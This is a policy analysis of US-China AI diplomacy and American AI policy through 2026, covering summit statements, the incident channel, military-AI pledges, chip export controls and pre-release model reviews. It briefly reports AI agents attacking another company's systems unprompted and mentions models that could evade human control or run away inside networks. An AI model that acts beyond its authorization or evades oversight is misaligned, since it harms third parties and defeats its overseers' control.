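| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent described a military rule; Xi called more generally for human control | Which decisions, and how involved |

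Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later argued for chip controls on behalf of Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans reported that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

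In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed on something much narrower. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's participation was new, but the statement was a small concession for Washington because the Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

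But the leaders didn't define control, which is difficult. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, a president with six minutes to approve it would still make the decision, but would have no time to check the system's work. The statement also gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command system, and it is hard to imagine either allowing that.

### Beijing, May 2026

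During Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, Bessent announced in a television interview that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), contains neither the protocol nor any mention of AI. The list includes 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market.

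One explanation is that Bessent was describing a plan, not an agreement. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls the protocol a "discussion" that would need progress before September. Fudan University (2026) likewise credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, which is a weaker claim than agreement on a protocol. The White House wrote the list for American workers and farmers, and may also have judged that they cared more about beef than AI. A promise to cooperate with China on AI would have seemed inconsistent with a year of talk about winning the AI race.

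Lee suggests, plausibly, that the subject came up because of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that Anthropic had recently made available to a limited group. Officials in Beijing at first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained vulnerable to them. That gave China a reason to want shared practices on cyberattacks and crisis communication. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington consider letting China use such models for defense.

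Bessent's explanation fits the idea of a race better. By his reasoning, the United States can talk to China about safety because it is ahead, so it would have less reason to talk once China caught up, even though two equal rivals would need a warning system at least as much. Anthropic's argument that a lead makes agreement easier has the same weakness. But Bessent was speaking from Beijing to American viewers, the domestic table in Putnam's terms, and a negotiator who has to justify talks with a rival to the public will naturally say that they come from strength.

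### Washington, September 2026

Talks for Xi's state visit to Washington began the weekend before the visit, when Bessent met Chinese officials for an eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism there. The Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that at the September talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

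This arrangement made the officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for AI safety talks. That helps because they meet often and answer directly to their presidents. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could also interrupt the AI talks, since China's Commerce Ministry planned to handle the follow-up through the same trade mechanism.

The White House published its account of the agreement late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council confirmed the agreement on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese expected it "in November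 2026."

The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text, issued a day later, uses "AI" throughout. The difference seems to have no practical effect, since both governments evidently mean the same technology. But it shows that American statements about what the two sides agreed do not always reliably indicate what the Chinese side will do. The American name could also mislead outsiders, because most people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and the channel is for incidents with existing AI.

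The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three meetings, and some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Yet Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The two governments may have settled such details in private. If they haven't, an official who learns that a Chinese model is running out of control in an American power company's network will have to work out whom to call.

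CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could be as useful in an AI emergency as the AI safety channel.

### How Trump and Kratsios described the deal

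Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins." ABC News describes him as playing down the need to slow AI's development. Around the time of Xi's visit, he was also reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump called AI a contest and agreed to a warning system with China in the same month, so different speakers or a change of government can't explain the contrast.

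Rejecting global rules can be reconciled with negotiating with Beijing because a warning system doesn't slow anyone down. Trump gave up no chips, accepted no limit on American models and promised no new law. Someone who wanted only to win the AI race could agree to those terms, particularly after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems over the summer without anyone asking them to.

Kratsios wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence, but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control." Stan adds that the administration had also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI.

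Washington and Beijing had agreed to the dialogue but not on how it fit into global AI governance. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a reporter asks whether the talks will be enough to govern AI globally. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomes the talks but says the United Nations should remain the main channel.

The American preference for bilateral talks has some practical merit. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese developers, and two governments can set up a telephone line faster than 90 can agree on a joint text. Officials from other countries also gain no say over American companies. But those countries lose out, because the agreement as announced would not require Washington to warn anyone in Brazil, for example, if an American model attacked a hospital there.

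### Whether the November exchange took place

In his New York speech on November 10, Bessent said the next Trump-Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." On November 17, EconoTimes still described the exchange as upcoming.

Trump and Xi met two days later. Bessent discussed the meeting on CNBC on November 20. The Reuters report of that interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers military AI, chips and trade but does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. November has ended, and it remains unclear whether officials held the exchange separately, treated the presidents' meeting as the exchange, or missed the date.

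Whether the talks took place matters because both governments had announced the date in writing, and keeping it required only a room and a few officials. Missing it so soon after the agreement would be a bad sign. But the lack of a public report doesn't show that they missed it, since governments often hold technical talks without publicizing them.

### Shenzhen: Trump on the APEC stage

Trump and Xi met on November 19 alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies that works by consensus and voluntary commitments. Before the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully.

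Reports of his next sentence differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI." Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust." Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), and Europa Press's Spanish report, *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026), describe him as opposing "globalist" regulation.

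None of these is an official transcript. If Trump said "robust," he was rejecting any strong rule for AI, including an American law or a firm deal with China. If he said "globalist," he was rejecting only rules from international bodies, as Kratsios had done in New Delhi.

"Globalist" seems more likely. Kratsios had used the word in September, and it sounds enough like "robust" for a reporter to confuse the two. Trump also added, "we won't allow that to happen," which makes more sense as a response to rules that other governments might impose. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also interprets the remark that way. But a pool reporter in the room heard "robust," so the wording remains unsettled, and the line is weak evidence that Trump opposes all strong AI rules.

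In either version, Trump announced no policy. IANS notes that he didn't identify a rule he would withdraw or an order he would sign, and that a leader's remarks at APEC don't commit its members to anything.

### Shenzhen: Bessent on military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. He described the agreement in three ways in the course of one interview:

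- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These promises differ in scope. A swarm of drones that picked its own targets during a small clash at sea would break the promise about "any" decisions, but the promises about "major" actions might not cover it.

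"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control," which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who switches the swarm on and then stops supervising it has still been involved in whatever it does hours later. But the Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. Armies are much more likely to hand a conventional strike to a machine than a nuclear one, so even a loose promise about conventional strikes addresses a more immediate problem.

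At the Shenzhen talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews. His statement is consistent with Bessent's account but much more general, and it contains no rule about military operations. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

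Bessent spoke of both cooperation and a race within minutes in the same interview. He called the military agreement a major achievement of the trip and said that it had "nothing to do with competition." He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Americans who watched the interview heard both messages, so in this case the administration told people at home the same thing it told Beijing.

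Whether Bessent's agreement contradicts Trump's speech depends on whether the disputed word was "globalist" or "robust." "Globalist" is likelier, and it doesn't describe a promise between two presidents, so on that version Trump rejected one kind of rule in his speech and accepted another in negotiations. If the word was "robust," the agreement fits his speech only if neither side intends to enforce it.

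### Real risk reduction, or statements without verification

Defenders of the bilateral deals can argue that they reduce risk without asking either country to stop competing. Two governments that both fear a runaway model, or a terrorist with a capable one, share an interest in prompt warnings. Even nonbinding statements can be informative when interests overlap. The talks also continued despite new chip restrictions in the week of the summit, as one would expect if officials in both capitals saw the talks as separate from the competition.

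A warning channel can work even without inspections. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese model breaks into the computers of American hospitals, and that 70 percent of such attacks are accidents and the rest are deliberate. If Beijing calls every attack an accident once the Americans have caught it, its message is worthless because the chance that the attack was an accident stays at 70 percent.

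A warning that arrives before the Americans notice anything is much more believable, because a deliberate attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending one. If Beijing sent such early warnings in half of all accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, an early warning would raise the chance that the attack was an accident from 70 percent to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.015), or about 96 percent. With that much confidence, an American president could send engineers instead of retaliating.

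The result in this example depends entirely on early warning, but the two governments haven't said publicly how soon one must alert the other, or about what. Each would sometimes have good reasons to stay quiet, because an alert about a runaway model could reveal that a secret model exists, how capable it is and how badly its developer guarded it.

Skeptics have a stronger case against the military agreement. Unlike a false warning about an accident, a breach might never be discovered, because a missile looks the same from the outside whether a person or a program chose its target. A country could keep a human in the process for years, then remove that person with a software update on the first day of a war, when speed mattered most. Each side will suspect the other of planning to do this, which gives it a reason to plan the same.

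After the September summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition," which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Neither the channel nor the military promise is aggressive in that sense, because neither would have stopped a company in either country from training a more powerful model.

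The incident channel is therefore more credible than the military promise, because both governments confirmed it in writing and each has selfish reasons to use it. But neither government has yet had to give anything up for either commitment. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on what counts as an incident and who will staff the channel without giving up any chips, so it will be hard to blame the competition between them if they don't.

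## Whether chip controls, budgets and testing matched the words

Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet given anything up for the incident channel, but other American AI policies have caused losses, mostly for private companies. American chipmakers have lost sales in China since 2022. In June 2026, one American developer withdrew two models and another delayed one because officials had told or asked them to. These policies are better evidence of the government's intentions than speeches are, but they would reveal more if the government had borne more of the losses itself.

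### Why chip controls slow only one side

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to anywhere in China. It tightened the rules a year later, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the second package closed loopholes and aimed to restrict Beijing's ability to buy or make high-end chips critical for military advantage.

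Companies train frontier models on huge numbers of these chips. A Chinese developer without enough of them has to train smaller models, wait longer or buy smuggled chips. An American developer gives up nothing and may gain, because chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers.

The chip controls hurt Nvidia without restraining OpenAI or Google, so they are poor evidence of whether the United States would limit its own AI. The best argument for counting them as a safety measure is Amodei's, that a longer lead gives America time to slow down. But neither administration promised, with the controls, to use the time that way.

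Nobody knows exactly what the controls cost Nvidia, because nobody knows what it would have sold without them. The best clue is from 2026, when Washington relaxed the rules and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate the controls would cost the company about $10 billion a year, minus whatever it earned by selling the same chips elsewhere.

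### The rule that Trump dropped before it took effect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite export controls without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, it issued a global rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give countries that accepted security conditions access to American models and large clusters of chips. The rule capped chip exports to particular countries and would have created a control category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

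Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, stop enforcing it in the meantime and issue a replacement "in the future," Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. That day, it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export controls. Together, these steps made American chips easier to buy and Chinese chips riskier to use, much as Vance had urged in Paris.

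People who want America to win the AI race can disagree about this rule. It would have made computing power harder for China to obtain through other countries, but it also annoyed potential customers such as India, as Kratsios later reminded his hosts in New Delhi. The administration said the rule "stifled American innovation," using the language of the AI race to justify looser controls on the technology it was competing to build.

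Dropping the rule may also have helped Chinese companies directly. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that for about a year the announcement left Chinese companies a way to get advanced chips outside China, and that it is unclear how many they got. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China dates from November 2023 and never lapsed, and that the bureau only clarified this on May 31, 2026. Both accounts could be right in practice, since a rule won't stop a sale if exporters think nobody is enforcing it. Either way, a government that put beating China above everything else is unlikely to have left the matter unclear for a year.

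### Selling chips to the other side in the race

In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. The policy took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials had previously applied a presumption of denial but would now judge each application separately.

The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). An applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, and the government also imposed a 25 percent tariff on them when they entered the United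 States on their way to China. The tariff could raise as much as $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that one country will win the AI race permanently. Someone who believed that a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates for the rest of the century would not sell a rival the equipment that rival most lacks, least of all for a share of the proceeds. Amodei made this objection at the time.

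The sales make more sense as part of a race for customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," presumably by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The H200 belongs to an older generation, so American companies with newer chips would keep an advantage. The strategy is reasonable if coming second is tolerable and the race has no finish line. It shows that the administration either doesn't fully believe its starkest race language or means something more commercial by it.

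However, the chip sales are not evidence of safety cooperation. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips, so the United States could have asked them to test their models for dangerous abilities in return. The published conditions protect American supply and guard against diversion, but they don't cover how the buyers will test the AI they build.

In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

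Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. If each had the full allowance, the United States was willing to let them buy a million chips in total. Beijing, which wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, let in far fewer. The Express Tribune reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Deliveries were therefore low more because of Beijing's limits than because of American restraint. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China.

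The day before, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centers. The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Singapore is on the list even though it is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes and helped lead the network's first joint test.

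The rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). He can therefore apply it strictly or leniently without rewriting it. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened its chip policy since taking office, so a foreign government would be unwise to infer a settled intention from any one decision.

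### A testing institute without the power to test

American officials told the summits that they would test frontier models, but the institute they created to do so has been small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, puts private investment in AI in the United States that year at $109.1 billion, which is nearly 11,000 times as much. Britain started the task force that became its own institute with £100 million in 2023. That was start-up money rather than an annual budget, so the British and American figures aren't directly comparable, but Britain was plainly willing to spend more on testing than the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

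The comparison with private investment is a little unfair, because testing a model costs far less than building one. It also doesn't measure how hard the government is racing, since companies are paying for most of the race. Egan and colleagues report that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing power for AI and that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that.

The institute's lack of legal power to make companies hand over models matters more than its budget. Egan and colleagues support American leadership in AI and oppose heavy regulation, but they warned in November 2025 that voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles and would probably not be enough as openness became more expensive for companies. They wanted officials to plan for mandatory testing in case the voluntary system failed.

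In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name as the summit hosts had done. Scott Wallsten, in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, describes this as dismantling the institute. In his view, the administration had shifted the institute's focus from safety evaluation toward deregulation and decided that testing frontier models before release was not the government's job.

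The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes a new regulator, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024. The accounting firm EY reports that the administration announced similar agreements with several other leading developers on May 5, 2026. More companies therefore took part under the new name. But the purpose changed from managing risks that countries share to protecting American security and setting standards, with much less talk of foreign partners.

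CAISI may also get more money. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would authorize $100 million a year for it, license outside auditors and require frontier developers to hire them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far but expresses doubt that it will pass. The $100 million would equal about 0.03 percent of the $320 billion that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest in AI in 2025.

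### From repealing reports to reviewing releases

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, ending AI developers' duty to report their test results. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order's two main sets of rules, on AI and cloud companies, as small. The repeal saved companies some paperwork but deprived the government of a source of information about dangerous models. Another president could restore the duties as easily as Trump removed them. The repeal matches the race language better than any other act in this record, because officials gave up a safety measure specifically to help American developers.

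In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos. An article on the legal news site Mondaq credits Mythos and other models skilled at hacking with changing the administration's mind about whether the government needed to be involved. But the administration was still hesitant, and on May 21 Trump called off the signing of a new executive order, saying he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead," as quoted by binarybreakaway in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

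Trump signed the order on June 2. Transformer reports that people saw the signing as a victory for Bessent and two other officials over David Sacks, who had tried to stop the order. Bessent had announced plans for an AI safety protocol with China less than three weeks earlier. His support for reviews at home makes the talks with Beijing look more sincere.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners.

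The order covers hacking but neither of the dangers that ministers had described at Seoul, which were models that could help someone make a biological weapon and models that could evade human control. A model that could do either but was poor at hacking might never qualify. Because the test is classified, American officials can't easily compare methods with foreign institutes, although they had founded a network for that purpose. The order also expressly rules out creating a mandatory license for new models.

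Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they lived, which gave companies reason to doubt that the system was voluntary. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of a technology, and customers who query a model never see its code or weights. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. A company sued on June 23.

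On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that Trump has created a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. The order's text and OpenAI's agreement to the delay are evidence against it. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its models will probably agree to most requests, so the critics have the stronger argument about the summer of 2026.

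It is harder to say whether the system still works this way, because the rules are secret. The administration finished its testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

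The administration's motive is also uncertain. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and wanted to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress points to this history but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials had no such dispute with OpenAI, so their request to that company two weeks later suggests that they did fear what these models could do.

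By September the administration had returned to a softer approach. On September 29, four days after announcing the incident channel with China, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. The accord extends well beyond hacking to biological and chemical threats. But Trump said it was only morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

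### Whether any of this limited American development

The government delayed or interrupted the release of several models in 2026, but none of these measures stopped an American company from training one. Developers can use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, said Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it. A company could keep racing during a 30-day review by using such a model to build the next one.

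A delayed release can still slow development indirectly, because the company earns less and learns less from its users. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The letter to Anthropic may have gone further. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to a model's weights probably counts as a release under export law, so the order could have applied to foreign researchers working on the weights inside the company. The September accord covers training, but only through controls that the companies run themselves. In November, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

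In June 2026, the administration was willing to give up some of America's commercial lead to keep dangerous hacking tools out of circulation, so it evidently did not believe that every safety measure would make America lose the race. This is evidence that it was concerned about AI's dangers. But it acted alone and in secret, and shut out allies as well as rivals, so its actions are not evidence that it was willing to work with other countries on those dangers.

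| Act | Scale | Cost | How easily reversed | Message it supports | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 and October 2023 | All of China | Perhaps $10 billion a year in lost Nvidia sales | Easily: Commerce can rewrite them | Racing | Whether a longer lead makes AI safer |
| Testing institute, from November 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024; voluntary tests | A small public budget | Easily, though it survived a change of president | Safety cooperation at first; mainly national security since June 2025 | Whether the renaming ended its safety mission |
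| Repeal of reporting duties, January 2025 | AI developers and cloud companies | Lost information for the government | Easily: a president can issue a new order | Racing | How much the reports had helped |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025, dropped in May | Worldwide | Little, because most duties never took effect | Commerce dropped it within four months | Racing, for both the rule and its repeal | Whether it protected America's lead or drove away customers |
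| H200 sales to China, from January 2026 | Ten approved buyers; $2.4 billion in one quarter | Part of America's lead in computing power, in exchange for revenue | Easily for future sales; not at all for delivered chips | A race for customers, but not a race to AGI | Whether dependence on American chips holds China back |
| Order on early access, June 2, 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities; up to 30 days | Delayed releases | Easily | Safety at home | Whether it is really voluntary |
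| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Two models, withdrawn from all users | Lost business for Anthropic | Easily: Commerce can withdraw a letter | Safety at home, without cooperation | Its legality, and whether it was partly a punishment |
| Accord with six companies, September 29, 2026 | Controls and audits for frontier models | The price of audits, if companies follow through | Easily: it has no legal force | Safety at home, weakly | Whether companies can police themselves |
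| Rule on overseas data centers, November 16, 2026 | More than 20 countries under arms embargoes, plus five others | Lost or delayed chip sales | Easily | Racing | Whether the main target is China's progress or dangers such as hacking |

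## How Beijing and other governments read the messages

Foreign governments could compare American speeches with the chip rules and model reviews, but few have said publicly what they concluded. Chinese officials tend to answer questions about Washington in stock phrases. Chinese scholars are more candid but don't speak for the government. Allies have mostly shown their views through their later actions.

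### Beijing's reply to Vance

The day after Vance's speech in Paris, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked China's Foreign Ministry about his remarks on "authoritarian regimes" and about the missing American signature. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer, as published in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), mentions neither Vance nor the United States. Guo said that China took AI safety seriously, helped developing countries and favored open-source technology. He added that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and overstretching the concept of national security.

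Guo had said nearly the same thing as the last part of this answer two days earlier, before Vance spoke, when someone asked him about DeepSeek (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM*, 2025). So although the line sounds like a rebuke to Vance, it reveals little about how Beijing took either his speech or the DeepSeek question.

China's state broadcaster was more willing to compare the signatories with the countries that refused, though it left most of the criticism to Westerners. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* quotes Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checker Full Fact, who thought Britain was risking its "hard-won credibility" on AI. It also quotes Amodei, who called the whole summit a "missed opportunity," a criticism that applied at least as much to the text China had signed.

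Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was blunter at a side event in Paris. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by CISS, a Tsinghua University research center, she said that years of American efforts to block China's technology had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She counted geopolitical interference as a third kind of AI safety problem, alongside the risks of developing AI and of using it. Her complaint was about American actions, and she made it on February 10, the day before Vance's speech, so the speech can't have provoked it.

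### How Chinese scholars read Washington

Three research assistants at a Fudan University center on AI governance published *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a long analysis of Trump's Beijing visit in May 2026. It compares American officials' statements on whether the two leaders discussed chips. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were "not a major topic." Trump first said the issue "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up."

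The researchers called this "inconsistent messaging" but didn't conclude that anyone was lying. They thought Washington was torn between keeping its technological lead and keeping its foreign customers, and the record of chip sales suggests something similar.

The researchers treated Congress in a similar way. Shortly before the visit, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied restrictions on the machines China needs to make advanced chips. They cited the bill as "domestic pressure" on an administration that was then approving chip sales, not as American policy. That was about right, since the bill had only cleared a committee.

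But the researchers were less careful to distinguish among their other sources. Their evidence of this pressure also included a White House memorandum accusing Chinese developers of copying American models, a report by Anthropic, and a remark by Secretary of State Marco Rubio that selling China the best technology would be "dumb." A company can't set export policy, and the White House and the secretary of state are part of the administration, not just sources of pressure on it. The researchers concluded from this mixture that a "binary logic" of American dominance and Chinese catching up shaped the whole debate in Washington. They discounted the House bill as a forecast of policy but still counted it as evidence of the country's mood.

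Other Chinese writers use American programs as a foil. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily contrasts the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it, with Chinese proposals that treat AI as a "global public good." The newspaper publishes in English, so the contrast was meant for foreigners at least as much as for Chinese readers.

Zhou Li, writing for a Chinese reading club in September 2026, found "deep contradictions" within the American government over who controls AI. His example was that the military had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, while the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Like the Fudan researchers, he attributed the inconsistency to division in Washington rather than deceit.

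Some Chinese scholars may assume more coordination. In an article on global AI governance, Zhang Dongdong (2024) acknowledges a grant from China's education ministry for a project on American "strategic narratives" in the AI era and how China should respond. A strategic narrative is a story that a state tells to get its way, so the project's title suggests that it treats American talk as serving a purpose, though the title doesn't show what the project found.

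This evidence shows that Chinese readers can distinguish a House committee from a president, and that an American official who blames Congress for a tough line may be believed. It doesn't prove how Xi's advisers read a senator's speech.

### A boast and a concession, as heard in China

Treasury Secretary Bessent told American viewers in May that "the two AI superpowers" were going to start talking, and that this was possible because the United States was ahead. He was trying to reassure Americans about their lead, but the Fudan researchers read the first half of his message as Washington's first public admission that China was a peer, though they also quoted him as saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us."

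In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu found the same pattern in the two governments' accounts of the meeting. Both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," but the White House linked it to aircraft and farm sales, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, extended it to cover respect for China's "core interests" and competition within "proper limits." American officials could think they had agreed only to pleasant wording, while Chinese officials thought they had secured a principle that they could later accuse Washington of violating.

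The Fudan researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. By that test, Washington should have looked sincere that month, since it had just approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip.

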